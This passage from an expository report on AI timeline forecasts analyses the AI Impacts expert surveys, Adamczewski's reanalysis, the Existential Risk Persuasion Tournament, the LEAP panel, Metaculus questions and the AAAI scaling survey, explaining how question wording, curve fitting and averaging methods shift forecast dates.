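| HLMI, both question forms combined | 2047 |
| HLMI, respondents asked for a probability | 2057 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled | 2073 |
| FAOL, both question forms combined | 2116 |

The date of 2073 comes from Adamczewski, who reanalysed the data in December 2024, and the others come from Grace and colleagues.

### Tasks and occupations

The 69 years between the even-odds dates for all tasks (HLMI) and all occupations (FAOL) are hard to explain, since random assignment should have given both questions respondents with much the same opinions. FAOL also came out later at every other probability:

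| Chance | HLMI | FAOL | Years away in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 | 4 and 14 |
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 8 and 28 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 | 24 and 93 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 87 and 820 |

For probabilities up to 50%, FAOL seemed three and a half to four times as far away as HLMI. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but they have suggested several possible causes.

Unlike the HLMI question, the FAOL question did not tell respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted, so their answers could allow for wars and other disasters. This difference could explain the whole gap only if respondents thought major disruption very likely. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years but FAOL only a 10% chance within 50 years. If the two events were the same and the condition were the only difference, respondents would have to expect at least an 80% chance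 of major disruption, because a 20% chance of undisrupted science times a 50% chance of HLMI already gives 10%.

Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and estimated when that would happen. Someone who has just said that a difficult job is a century from being automatable can hardly give an earlier date for all jobs. The HLMI question did not follow questions like these, so respondents may have pictured ordinary tasks and overlooked the hardest ones.

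The forecasts for single tasks give this explanation some support. Other respondents put the even-odds date for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away. That is three years later than the date for HLMI, which is supposed to include every task. Both forecasts could be right, because a machine could be better than human mathematicians and still fail at a problem none of them has solved. But people who had that problem in mind would probably have given a later date for HLMI.

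In their preprint of January 2024, Grace and colleagues suggested that respondents might think of occupations as including physical work and of tasks as something a computer does. The survey's estimates make this unlikely to be the main cause of the gap between HLMI and FAOL. Respondents expected that in 17 years a machine would be able to install the wiring in a new house, which is sooner than HLMI and far sooner than FAOL. Some physical jobs are harder than wiring, but they would have to be much harder to explain the 93-year estimate for FAOL.

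**Feasibility and adoption.** The word "occupation" may make people think of employers, licences and trade unions, so some respondents may have estimated when machines will actually replace workers, although the instructions asked about feasibility, not adoption. Grace and colleagues suggested this from their experience of testing the questions, and the answers can't show how many people made the mistake. The peer-reviewed version of October 2025 leaves out this explanation and the one about physical work.

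Respondents may also think that an occupation is more than a set of tasks. A machine might be able to write a school's timetable, manage its budget and interview its teachers, but not run the school. But running a school is also a task, so the HLMI definition should already cover it.

Question order looks like the most promising explanation and would be easy to test. The organisers could ask half of the FAOL group about full automation first and the other half after the questions on single occupations. They could test the condition about science in the same way, by adding it to the FAOL question for a random half of respondents.

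### Asking for a year or a probability

The second large difference comes from the two question forms. People asked for the year gave a combined even-odds date for HLMI 17 years away, while people asked for the probability gave one 34 years away. The two forms should produce the same date, since someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should give that answer in either form.

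The effect is just as clear in the median answers before any curve fitting, which Adamczewski lists:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

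In one form of the question, the probability of HLMI reaches 10% after 5 years and 50% after 20 years. In the other form, these times double to 10 and 40 years. The waiting time also doubles in the combined forecasts.

The longest period differs between the last two columns because the first survey mistakenly used 40 years for HLMI and 50 for everything else. The organisers have kept the discrepancy so that each survey can be compared with earlier ones.

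Forecasts for specific occupations show the same pattern. Respondents asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Of those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, only about 15% named a year after 2043.

Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate. There are at least three plausible reasons for the difference, though none has been tested on these respondents:

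- Asking for the year when the chance will reach 90% suggests that it will reach 90% at some point. A respondent who doubts this has to type "never" into a box meant for a number.
- The years in the question may serve as a scale. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may give a low figure for the first and a high figure for the last, whatever those years happen to be.
- Some people misunderstood what the three probabilities meant. The chance of HLMI within 20 years includes the chance within 10, so the numbers should never fall. Grace and colleagues removed answers where they did fall, and found 67 participants who seemed to be dividing 100% among the three periods.

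The last mistake would make forecasts look later than respondents intended. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 20% chance that HLMI will arrive in the first ten years, a 30% chance in the next ten and a 50% chance in the twenty after that. The correct answers are cumulative: 20%, 50% and 100%. If the respondent enters 20%, 30% and 50% instead, the even-odds date moves from 20 years away to 40. The team could identify respondents who made this mistake only if their probabilities fell on at least one question. An unknown number made the mistake but gave probabilities that always rose, so their answers stayed in the data.

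AI Impacts says in its FAQ that it noticed these effects in earlier surveys and has kept all the wordings for that reason. Grace lists inconsistency between wordings among the survey's most serious limitations. She thinks using several versions limits the problem, since a survey with only one would have the same weakness without revealing it.

The difference between the two forms, 17 years, is larger than the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved between 2022 and 2023. Both surveys used the two forms in equal shares, so the difference between them doesn't explain the movement. In 2023, even the people who supplied probabilities had an even-odds date 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both forms combined in 2022.

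### From three answers to a curve

Researchers need a curve for each respondent because they can't average years from one question form with probabilities from the other. Curves also let them compare surveys from different years, since "within 20 years" meant by 2042 in one survey and by 2043 in the next.

Grace and colleagues use a gamma distribution, a family of curves for waiting times. Its probability density, which shows how the chance of arrival is spread over the years, is

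f(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k),

where t is the number of years from now. The parameter θ stretches or compresses the whole curve in time, and k controls its shape. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. The cumulative distribution F(t) is the area under this density up to year t.

A computer tries different values of k and θ until F(t) comes as close as possible to the respondent's answers. For someone who gave the years t₁, t₂ and t₃, the original analysis minimises the squared error,

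(F(t₁) − 0.1)² + (F(t₂) − 0.5)² + (F(t₃) − 0.9)².

Two adjustable numbers are enough to match two points, but the third then has to fall wherever the curve happens to go. Here are two respondents, the first with the median answers for HLMI and the second invented:

| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent's answers | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years |
| Gamma curve with k = 1.5 | 5 years | 20 years | 53 years |
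| Second respondent's answers | 10 years | 20 years | 150 years |
| Gamma curve with k = 4.5 | 10 years | 20 years | 35 years |

The first curve fits well. The second respondent thinks HLMI will probably come in about 20 years but sees a real chance of a very long delay, and no gamma curve has that shape.

Minimising the squared error nevertheless gives roughly the second curve in the table, because missing the 90% answer adds so little to the total. On that curve, HLMI is practically certain to arrive within 150 years, while the respondent said 90%. This error of 10 percentage points adds 0.1² = 0.01, which is the most that overestimating this answer can add, since no probability exceeds 100%. Moving the curve towards the 90% answer would create larger errors at the other two points.

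But the difference between 90% and near certainty is large when measured in odds. The respondent left a one in ten chance that HLMI would take more than 150 years, and the curve reduces that to less than one in a billion. Adamczewski found a real respondent who gave 90% for 150 years but whose curve showed 99.98%, an error in the odds by a factor of 777.

He recommends a different measure of error, the log loss. If p is the respondent's probability and q is the curve's, the loss at each point is

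−[p · log q + (1 − p) · log(1 − q)].

When p is 90% and q approaches 100%, log(1 − q) falls without limit, so the penalty grows without limit. The computer now has to find a compromise that takes the third answer into account.

Adamczewski also tried curves of his own design that pass through all three points. The method is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves so others could check the results. He estimates that more than 15% of the original fits were extremely poor, yet neither the new measure of error nor the new curves changed the combined forecast much. This is probably partly because most of the original fits were acceptable, but he says he doesn't fully understand why the effect was so small.

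### Averaging the curves

Once every respondent has a curve, one can average either everyone's probabilities for a given year or everyone's years for a given probability.

Taking the mean of the years doesn't work because a few very late answers can dominate it. The mean answer for when FAOL would reach a 50% probability was about 784,000 years away. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, and only about 390 people answered this version of the question, so a single "never" would add roughly 250,000 years to the mean. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem because no respondent can answer below 0%.

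Grace and colleagues therefore take the mean of the probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median. Three invented respondents show how much this can matter. Each has the curve

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m),

where m is the number of years until the chance reaches 50%. Clara's m is 10 years, David's is 40 and Emma's is 50.

| Years from now | Clara | David | Emma | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
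| 10 | 50% | 16% | 13% | 26% | 16% |
| 26 | 84% | 36% | 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 40 | 94% | 50% | 43% | 62% | 50% |
| 200 | 100% | 97% | 94% | 97% | 97% |

Because of Clara's early forecast, the mean reaches 50% after about 26 years, although the other two people think HLMI is unlikely to come that soon. The median follows David's curve throughout and reaches 50% after 40 years. After 200 years the mean is below the median, because Emma's remaining doubts lower the mean but don't affect the median.

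The median gives the same result whether it is taken over probabilities or over dates. After 40 years the median probability is 50%, and the median of the three 50% dates is also 40 years. Adamczewski chose the median for this reason.

The median's weakness is that it ignores how far the other answers are from the middle. If Clara changed her 50% date from 10 years to 1, the group's median would still be 40 years, but the mean of the probabilities would reach 50% after about 18 years instead of 26. If Emma changed hers from 50 years to 5,000, the median would again stay the same, but the mean would reach 50% after about 45 years.

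The survey data show the same pattern as the example. In every case that Adamczewski plotted, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it. The median therefore gives a more confident forecast, with more of the probability concentrated in fewer decades.

The effect is strongest for FAOL. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents give very low probabilities, and a small group with high ones raises the mean. For 2080 and 2100, the responses form two big clusters, near 0% and near 100%. Even for 2500, when most respondents' curves are close to 100%, a substantial minority with lower probabilities keeps the mean well below the median, so the mean curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

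Sarma and colleagues describe 2047 as a "median estimate", but it is the year in which the mean of all the curves reaches 50%, not the middle respondent's estimate.

Many forecasting researchers prefer a third kind of average, the **geometric mean of odds**. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. To combine n forecasts, they multiply the odds, take the nth root and convert the result back to a probability.

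This method gives much more weight to differences between very small or very large probabilities. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts:

| Forecasts | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

Someone who says 0.1% thinks the event is ten times less likely than someone who says 1% does. This difference hardly affects the ordinary mean, but it does affect the geometric mean. That is an advantage if the person who says 0.1% has good reasons for being so sure, and a disadvantage if that person is overconfident.

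The method fails on the survey data because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, or have fitted curves that a computer rounds to those values. A 0% forecast has odds of zero, and multiplying by zero makes the whole group's forecast 0%, even if everyone else said 50%. A single 100% forecast likewise makes the group's forecast 100%. If the group contains both, the result is undefined.

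One could cap extreme forecasts, for example by treating everything below 1% as 1% and everything above 99% as 99%, but the result depends heavily on the chosen limits. Adamczewski tried several and found that the geometric mean roughly matched the ordinary mean when he set them at 10% and 90%. He considers those limits far too severe, since the survey itself asked for the years when the chance would reach 10% and 90%.

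### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski treated HLMI and FAOL as two descriptions of the same event and pooled the answers. More people had answered about HLMI, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight. He then took the median of his own curves.

| Chance | Original, HLMI only | Reanalysis, HLMI and FAOL pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 2048 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2073 |
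| 80% | 2110 | 2103 |

Adamczewski also shows how far apart the respondents were. For 2048, a quarter of them had a probability below 1% and another quarter had a probability above 60%. For 2103, a quarter were below 25%, while at least a quarter were at or very near 100%. Part of this range comes from the wording, because people with the same opinion could have received different questions. He acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided.

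His main argument for pooling is that readers tend to remember only one date, even though Grace and colleagues reported both. He looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Most readers of those articles would never learn that the survey's FAOL date was nearly seventy years later.

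Pooling makes sense if the gap is purely an effect of wording, but if respondents had two different events in mind, the pooled date describes neither. Only one of the two questions includes the condition about disruption to science, so a pooled forecast also mixes conditional and unconditional answers. Adamczewski replies that the original analysis already combines the two question forms, whose answers differ by a factor of two, and that anyone who objects to pooling on principle should object to that as well.

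Nearly all of the shift from 2047 to 2073 came from pooling the HLMI and FAOL questions rather than from using the median. When Adamczewski kept the two questions separate, his method gave dates for a 50% chance that were very close to the original ones. The original averaging method would also have produced a date in the early 2070s if Grace and colleagues had pooled the questions. In 2051, for example, the mean curve for HLMI is slightly above 50% and the one for FAOL is at 20%, which gives a pooled probability of about 36%. By 2110 the curves are at roughly 80% and 50%, which gives 65%. The pooled curve crosses 50% between those years, probably around 2071.

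Using the median instead of the mean makes a much larger difference away from the 50% mark. Adamczewski's pooled median reaches only 20% in 2048, while the pooled mean would be around 36% in 2051. The median reaches 80% in 2103, while the mean would reach only 65% in 2110.

He rates his own confidence in each change:

| Change | Confidence that it is an improvement |
|---|---|
| Showing the range of answers | Very high |
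| Curves that match all three points | High |
| Pooling HLMI and FAOL | Moderate |
| Using the median | Very low |

In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts said the report introduced several improvements, but Adamczewski does not claim that the median is one of them. He calls the original mean of probabilities "a reasonable option" and says he chose the median only for convenience.

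Another problem with taking the median of this pool is that it can depend on the least typical answers in each group. Suppose three people give HLMI chances of 30%, 50% and 70% by some year, and three others give FAOL chances of 0%, 2% and 10%. The median of all six is 20%, which is determined entirely by the highest FAOL answer (10%) and the lowest HLMI answer (30%). The real answers overlap more than these, but most FAOL probabilities for the next few decades are so low that the same thing happens to some degree.

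The mean uses every answer and is simple to interpret. It is the chance of HLMI by a given year if someone picks a respondent at random and adopts that person's forecast. It also reflects the views of a minority that expects HLMI very soon, which matters to anyone who has to prepare for an early arrival. Grace and colleagues kept the mean in the peer-reviewed version, published ten months after the reanalysis, and again reported 2047 and 2116 as separate results.

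## Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and Metaculus

The AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes, and respondents don't have to defend their answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters argued about their forecasts for months. The institute now also questions a standing panel of experts about once a month. Since 2020 the website Metaculus has collected forecasts of general AI, which anyone can submit. Forecasts from these sources give general AI a 50% chance of arriving by dates that range from 2028 to 2060, depending on the group and the definition.

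### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) mainly covered dangers to humanity, such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. It ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Two of its 59 questions were about the arrival of general AI.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament began. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later, superforecasters and experts debated each other. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

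One question about general AI asked for the chance that Nick Bostrom, who ran the poll of 2012–13 with Müller, would affirm by a given year that it existed. The other asked when a single system would be able to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, a conversation in which human judges try hard to tell the machine from a person
- answer questions well across many fields of expertise
- solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews
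- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play

Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the median answers as they stood on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT:

| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms general AI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| By 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
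| By 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Number who answered | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |
| One system can do all four things, 50% date | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Number who answered | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |

All the groups thought general AI was likely by 2100 and disagreed mostly about the next few decades. The experts' date of 2046 was 14 years earlier than the one from AI Impacts' survey that summer, but the two aren't directly comparable, because a system could do all four things and still be far from HLMI. The groups were also very small. Only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom, so one person could have moved their median by several points.

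After the tournament, a larger group of participants answered a follow-up survey, without bonuses or discussion. It defined general AI as cheap systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation of the world. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070 and the median expert 25%. The superforecasters had given a higher chance, 20.5%, to Bostrom affirming by 2050 that general AI exists, even though that deadline was twenty years earlier.

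The harder definition probably explains part of the drop. Another likely cause is the change in who answered, since 78 superforecasters responded to the follow-up but only about 30 had answered the Bostrom question. People who choose to answer a question about general AI may expect it sooner than those who skip it. ChatGPT came out during the follow-up survey, but these answers can't show its effect because the definition and the respondents also changed.

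Skilled forecasters outside the tournament gave very different answers. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, put the chance of general AI at 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050, again defining it by a hard Turing test. The tournament's superforecasters had given a 1% chance by 2030 and about 21% by 2050 that Bostrom would affirm that general AI exists. The difference between the two events hardly explains the roughly thirtyfold gap for 2030. Superforecasters earned their title on questions that ran for two years at most, and accuracy over that span may be little help in judging whose forecast for 2050 is better.

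### Why the debate changed few minds

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers hoped to combine experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill into a better joint forecast. The two groups did not converge: in the final forecasts, the median expert still gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. On the question about the four abilities, their dates were still 14 years apart.

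Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this is puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they mainly looked for support for their existing beliefs, since no result would embarrass them for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, which fits that explanation. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

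Participants who commented on the institute's announcement blamed the format. They had argued in comment threads with about a dozen people, most of them anonymous, and one remembered waiting more than a week for replies. Many participants had left by then, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

A later study suggests that a better format would not have helped much. The institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. After 50 to 100 hours on the subject, they understood each other's arguments but had hardly changed their estimates. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the results in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris,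 2024). However, the institute deliberately chose people with opposite views, who may be the hardest to persuade.

The same two groups gave nearly identical forecasts for general AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about what such systems would do, and how soon. How much a person fears AI is therefore a poor guide to whether they expect general AI this century.

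The tournament recorded reasons much better than a survey does, because each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments. One team attributed the disagreement over dates to "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". Forecasters with early dates pointed to the models of the previous year or two, while those with late dates pointed to 75 years of failed optimism. Teams also cited Metaculus and the AI Impacts survey as reasons for their own dates, so agreement between the tournament and these sources is not fully independent evidence.

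A tournament is worse at representing a profession. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Participants also stopped updating their tournament forecasts on 31 October 2022, and the follow-up survey defined general AI differently. The tournament therefore gives a detailed record of opinion just before ChatGPT but cannot show how opinion on general AI changed afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the shorter-range questions have begun to resolve, so others can check how accurate the participants were.

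### Asking the same experts every month

The institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025 and plans to run it for three years, according to *Introducing LEAP*. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and 60 superforecasters. About 1,400 members of the public also answer, for comparison.

When the forecast date changes from one AI Impacts survey to the next, part of the change may come from who replied. Comparing the same people's answers over time avoids this problem. Karger argued for this kind of tracking in 2024, pointing out that economists have regularly collected forecasts of growth and unemployment since the 1960s.

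In the first round and again in April and May 2026, panelists estimated how important AI will be by 2040. They used a scale devised by Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

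Those rises were small partly because larger changes in individual answers nearly cancelled out. About 15% of participants raised their estimate by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. Two surveys of different people could have shown the higher average, but not these individual changes. For general AI, the institute reported dates from the 2026 round alone, so the panel does not yet show whether its members have changed their answers to that question.

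A combined forecast mixes each expert's own uncertainty with disagreement between experts. A panel can separate the two by also asking each person for their full range of dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for roughly half of the variation across all questions.

The panel also collects written reasons, which totalled 1.7 million words by late 2025. Its organisers chose its members, whereas AI Impacts invited everyone who had published at certain venues. People who agree to answer questions every month are probably more interested in forecasting than their colleagues, and the practice may gradually make them think more like forecasters. The panel is therefore better than a survey for tracking how particular people's views change, but worse for estimating what AI researchers in general believe.

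### What "80% before 2100, median 2050" means

In the 2026 round, the institute defined general AI as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that only matched an average desk worker, like the one in the report's opening example, would fail this test however many jobs it could do. The definition is easier to meet than HLMI in that the system needs no robot body and can cost more.

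Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, and the year this would happen if it did. The median chance was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

It is easy to read this as a 50% chance by 2050, and the institute's own heading mentions "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" without repeating the condition. But the experts gave that year on the assumption that general AI arrives before 2100, and they had left a 20% chance that it would not. The overall chance is

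P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

The same multiplication works for the other dates the experts gave:

| Year | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional forecast reaches even odds when the conditional forecast reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. This happens between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if the probability is spread evenly over those years. For superforecasters, the overall chance by 2047 is also about 40%.

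These results are approximate because medians across people do not multiply exactly. Take three invented panelists:

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Hanna | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Ivan | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

The medians of the two answers are 80% and 50%, as in the real panel, but the median overall chance is 30% rather than 40%. If Frank and Ivan swapped their answers in the middle column, the overall chances would be 48%, 16% and 47.5%. The median overall chance would then be 47.5%, although the medians of the separate answers would not change. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each panelist's answers first and then taking the median.

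The panelists were also forecasting their own future opinion. A vote can settle the question without anyone testing a machine in every occupation, but a majority might recognise general AI years late or declare it too early. The institute would have to keep the panel going, or bring it back, to hold a vote in 2050.

The institute misreported the answers to an earlier question about rapid AI progress. It had asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, but it presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows why these are different. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance and is sure that every panelist will correctly judge whether it happened. The most likely share of panelists choosing "rapid" is then zero, because there is a 70% chance that none of them will.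 The institute corrected its wording. The general AI question avoids this confusion by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

Murphy and colleagues found that most of the panel's forecasts were far more cautious than the public warnings of AI company leaders. That caution does not necessarily make the forecasts more accurate. In the 2026 round, the median expert expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks of up to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR had already estimated 3.1 hours for one model before the round closed.

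### Metaculus and its two definitions

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI, both opened in 2020. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, originally had the title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, without the word "weakly". To meet its original criteria, "a single unified software system" must be able to:

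- pass a Turing test of the type used for the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a version of the Winograd test, which uses sentences that take common sense to understand
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play

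The system must also be able to explain what it is doing, which rules out a simple combination of four specialised programs. Its developers must demonstrate these abilities or credibly state that it has them. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is the harder question. A copy with the same title on Manifold, another forecasting site, lists the criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send images and sound as well as text. It must also answer expert questions, solve programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. The persuasion tournament used nearly the same list but replaced the car with the Atari game.

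Each forecaster enters a probability curve and can change it at any time. Metaculus combines everyone's latest curves, giving more weight to recent ones, so the 1,700 people listed on the weak question do not all influence the result equally. The community median is the date at which the combined curve crosses 50%. Like AI Impacts' date of 2047, it is not the median of the dates given by individual forecasters.

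### How the Metaculus dates moved

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | Years away | General AI | Years away | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 | – | – | The Decoder |
| Around early 2022 | October 2042 | 21 | – | – | The Decoder |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 5–6 | 2040 | 17–18 | Hadshar |
| Around early 2023 | January 2026 | 3 | – | – | The Decoder |
| February 2025 | – | – | April 2030 | 5.1 | Metaculus |
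| August 2025 | April 2027 | 1.7 | – | – | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | 2.0 | June 2033 | 7.6 | Metaculus |
| Around March 2026 | April 2028 | 2.1 | August 2032 | 6.4 | Metaculus |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 2.0 | – | – | Metaculus |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | 2.1 | October 2032 | 6.2 | Metaculus |

The weak question's date fell by about 14 years between early 2022 and October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and by only about two more years afterwards. The harder question's date was also falling before ChatGPT. One team in the persuasion tournament noted that it had dropped by 15 years in recent months, and attributed this to the new language and image models.

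In the AI Impacts surveys, by contrast, the forecast date for HLMI hardly moved until after the summer of 2022. The Metaculus community may have noticed the new models sooner than AI researchers did. But it was also forecasting much easier events, and a better chatbot is more direct progress toward passing a Turing test than toward building a machine that can do every job.

In October 2022 the Metaculus community was also more optimistic than the tournament's participants. Its median for the question that included assembling a model car was 2040, six years before the experts' date and twenty years before the superforecasters', even though the tournament's question did not require the system to assemble anything.

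Metaculus can date a change in opinion to within weeks, which surveys a year or more apart cannot. It is much worse at showing whose opinion changed, because anyone can join and the published median date does not separate AI researchers from hobbyists. That date can change because people change their minds, newcomers bring different views, or a few regulars update more often than everyone else.

### Why the weak question's date moved later

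Between August 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, from April 2027 to August 2028, even though AI models improved over the same period.

Much of the explanation is that time passed without anyone meeting the criteria, which moves an even-odds date later, as with Legg's 2011 forecast. In August 2025 the community gave a 25% chance that a system would meet them by 9 January 2026. If a share *q* of the old probability has passed, the new median is halfway through what remains, at the point where the old curve reached

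*q* + (1 − *q*)/2 = (1 + *q*)/2.

With *q* = 25%, this is 62.5%. The old curve reached 50% in April 2027 and 75% in June 2030, so the new median would fall around November 2028 if the probability were spread evenly between those dates. It would be somewhat earlier if more of the probability came early in that period.

Assuming again that the probability was spread evenly, about 36% of the probability in the August 2025 forecast was on dates that had passed by late July 2026. The median of the remaining probability would have been at the forecast's 68% point, around the middle of 2029. The community's actual date was August 2028, most of a year earlier. Forecasters therefore seem to have become slightly more optimistic since August 2025, even though their date moved later. Some of the difference could come from people who had not returned to the site, because their old curves would still put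 probability on dates that had passed.

The criteria also matter, because models can improve a lot without coming closer to meeting them. AI companies want systems that write software and do office work, and have little reason to teach one an old Atari game in under 100 hours. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is a bigger problem, because companies train their models on huge amounts of internet text, where practice exams are common, and outsiders can rarely check how many a model has seen. A newer model could therefore be harder to qualify even if it is better at mathematics.

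The passage of time explains less of the harder question's movement in 2025. Its median date went from April 2030 in February to June 2033 in late October. In February the community gave only a 25% chance of general AI by October 2026, so perhaps 10% of the probability fell on dates that had passed by the end of October 2025. Ruling out those dates would move the median only to about late 2031. The rest of the delay must reflect greater doubt or a change in who was forecasting. By July 2026 the median had moved earlier again, to October 2032.

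## Surveys that ask other people or other questions

Early in 2025, news sites reported that three quarters of AI researchers doubted that existing methods would lead to general AI. A year later, a group of AI safety leaders gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. In October 2026, more than a fifth of the researchers in another poll said general AI already existed. These results conflict less than they seem to, because different people answered different questions.

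### The AAAI survey on scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs one of the six venues from which AI Impacts recruits its respondents. Its president at the time, Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, brought together 24 experienced researchers, including Rodney Brooks, to write a report on the state of the field. The group also sent a questionnaire to the society's whole community, and 475 people replied. According to AAAI (2025), 67% of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in company research, just over half were in North America, and about a fifth were students.

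One question was whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce general AI. Scaling up means building larger models and training them with more data and computing power. Of the answers, 76% were "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported this as the view of 76% of all 475 respondents on large language models. That may overstate the number of people, since some respondents may have skipped the question, and it narrows the question from current AI approaches to large language models.

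Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other AI with a physical body. If the share for general AI was between these, the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people, rather than the 360 it would represent if everyone had answered. It is still a clear majority of those who answered, but people who chose the topic may have had firmer opinions about it than those who skipped it.

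The question also covered all current approaches, not just language models. Anyone who doubts that scaling up all of today's methods will be enough must also doubt that scaling up language models alone will be. Live Science's version therefore follows from the answers, but it leaves out the respondents' doubts about the other current approaches.

Fortune (2025) cited the result as support for Yann LeCun in an article about company leaders who say that general AI is close. But the question was about how researchers will reach general AI, not when. The chance of general AI by a given year is

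P = s + (1 − s) × n,

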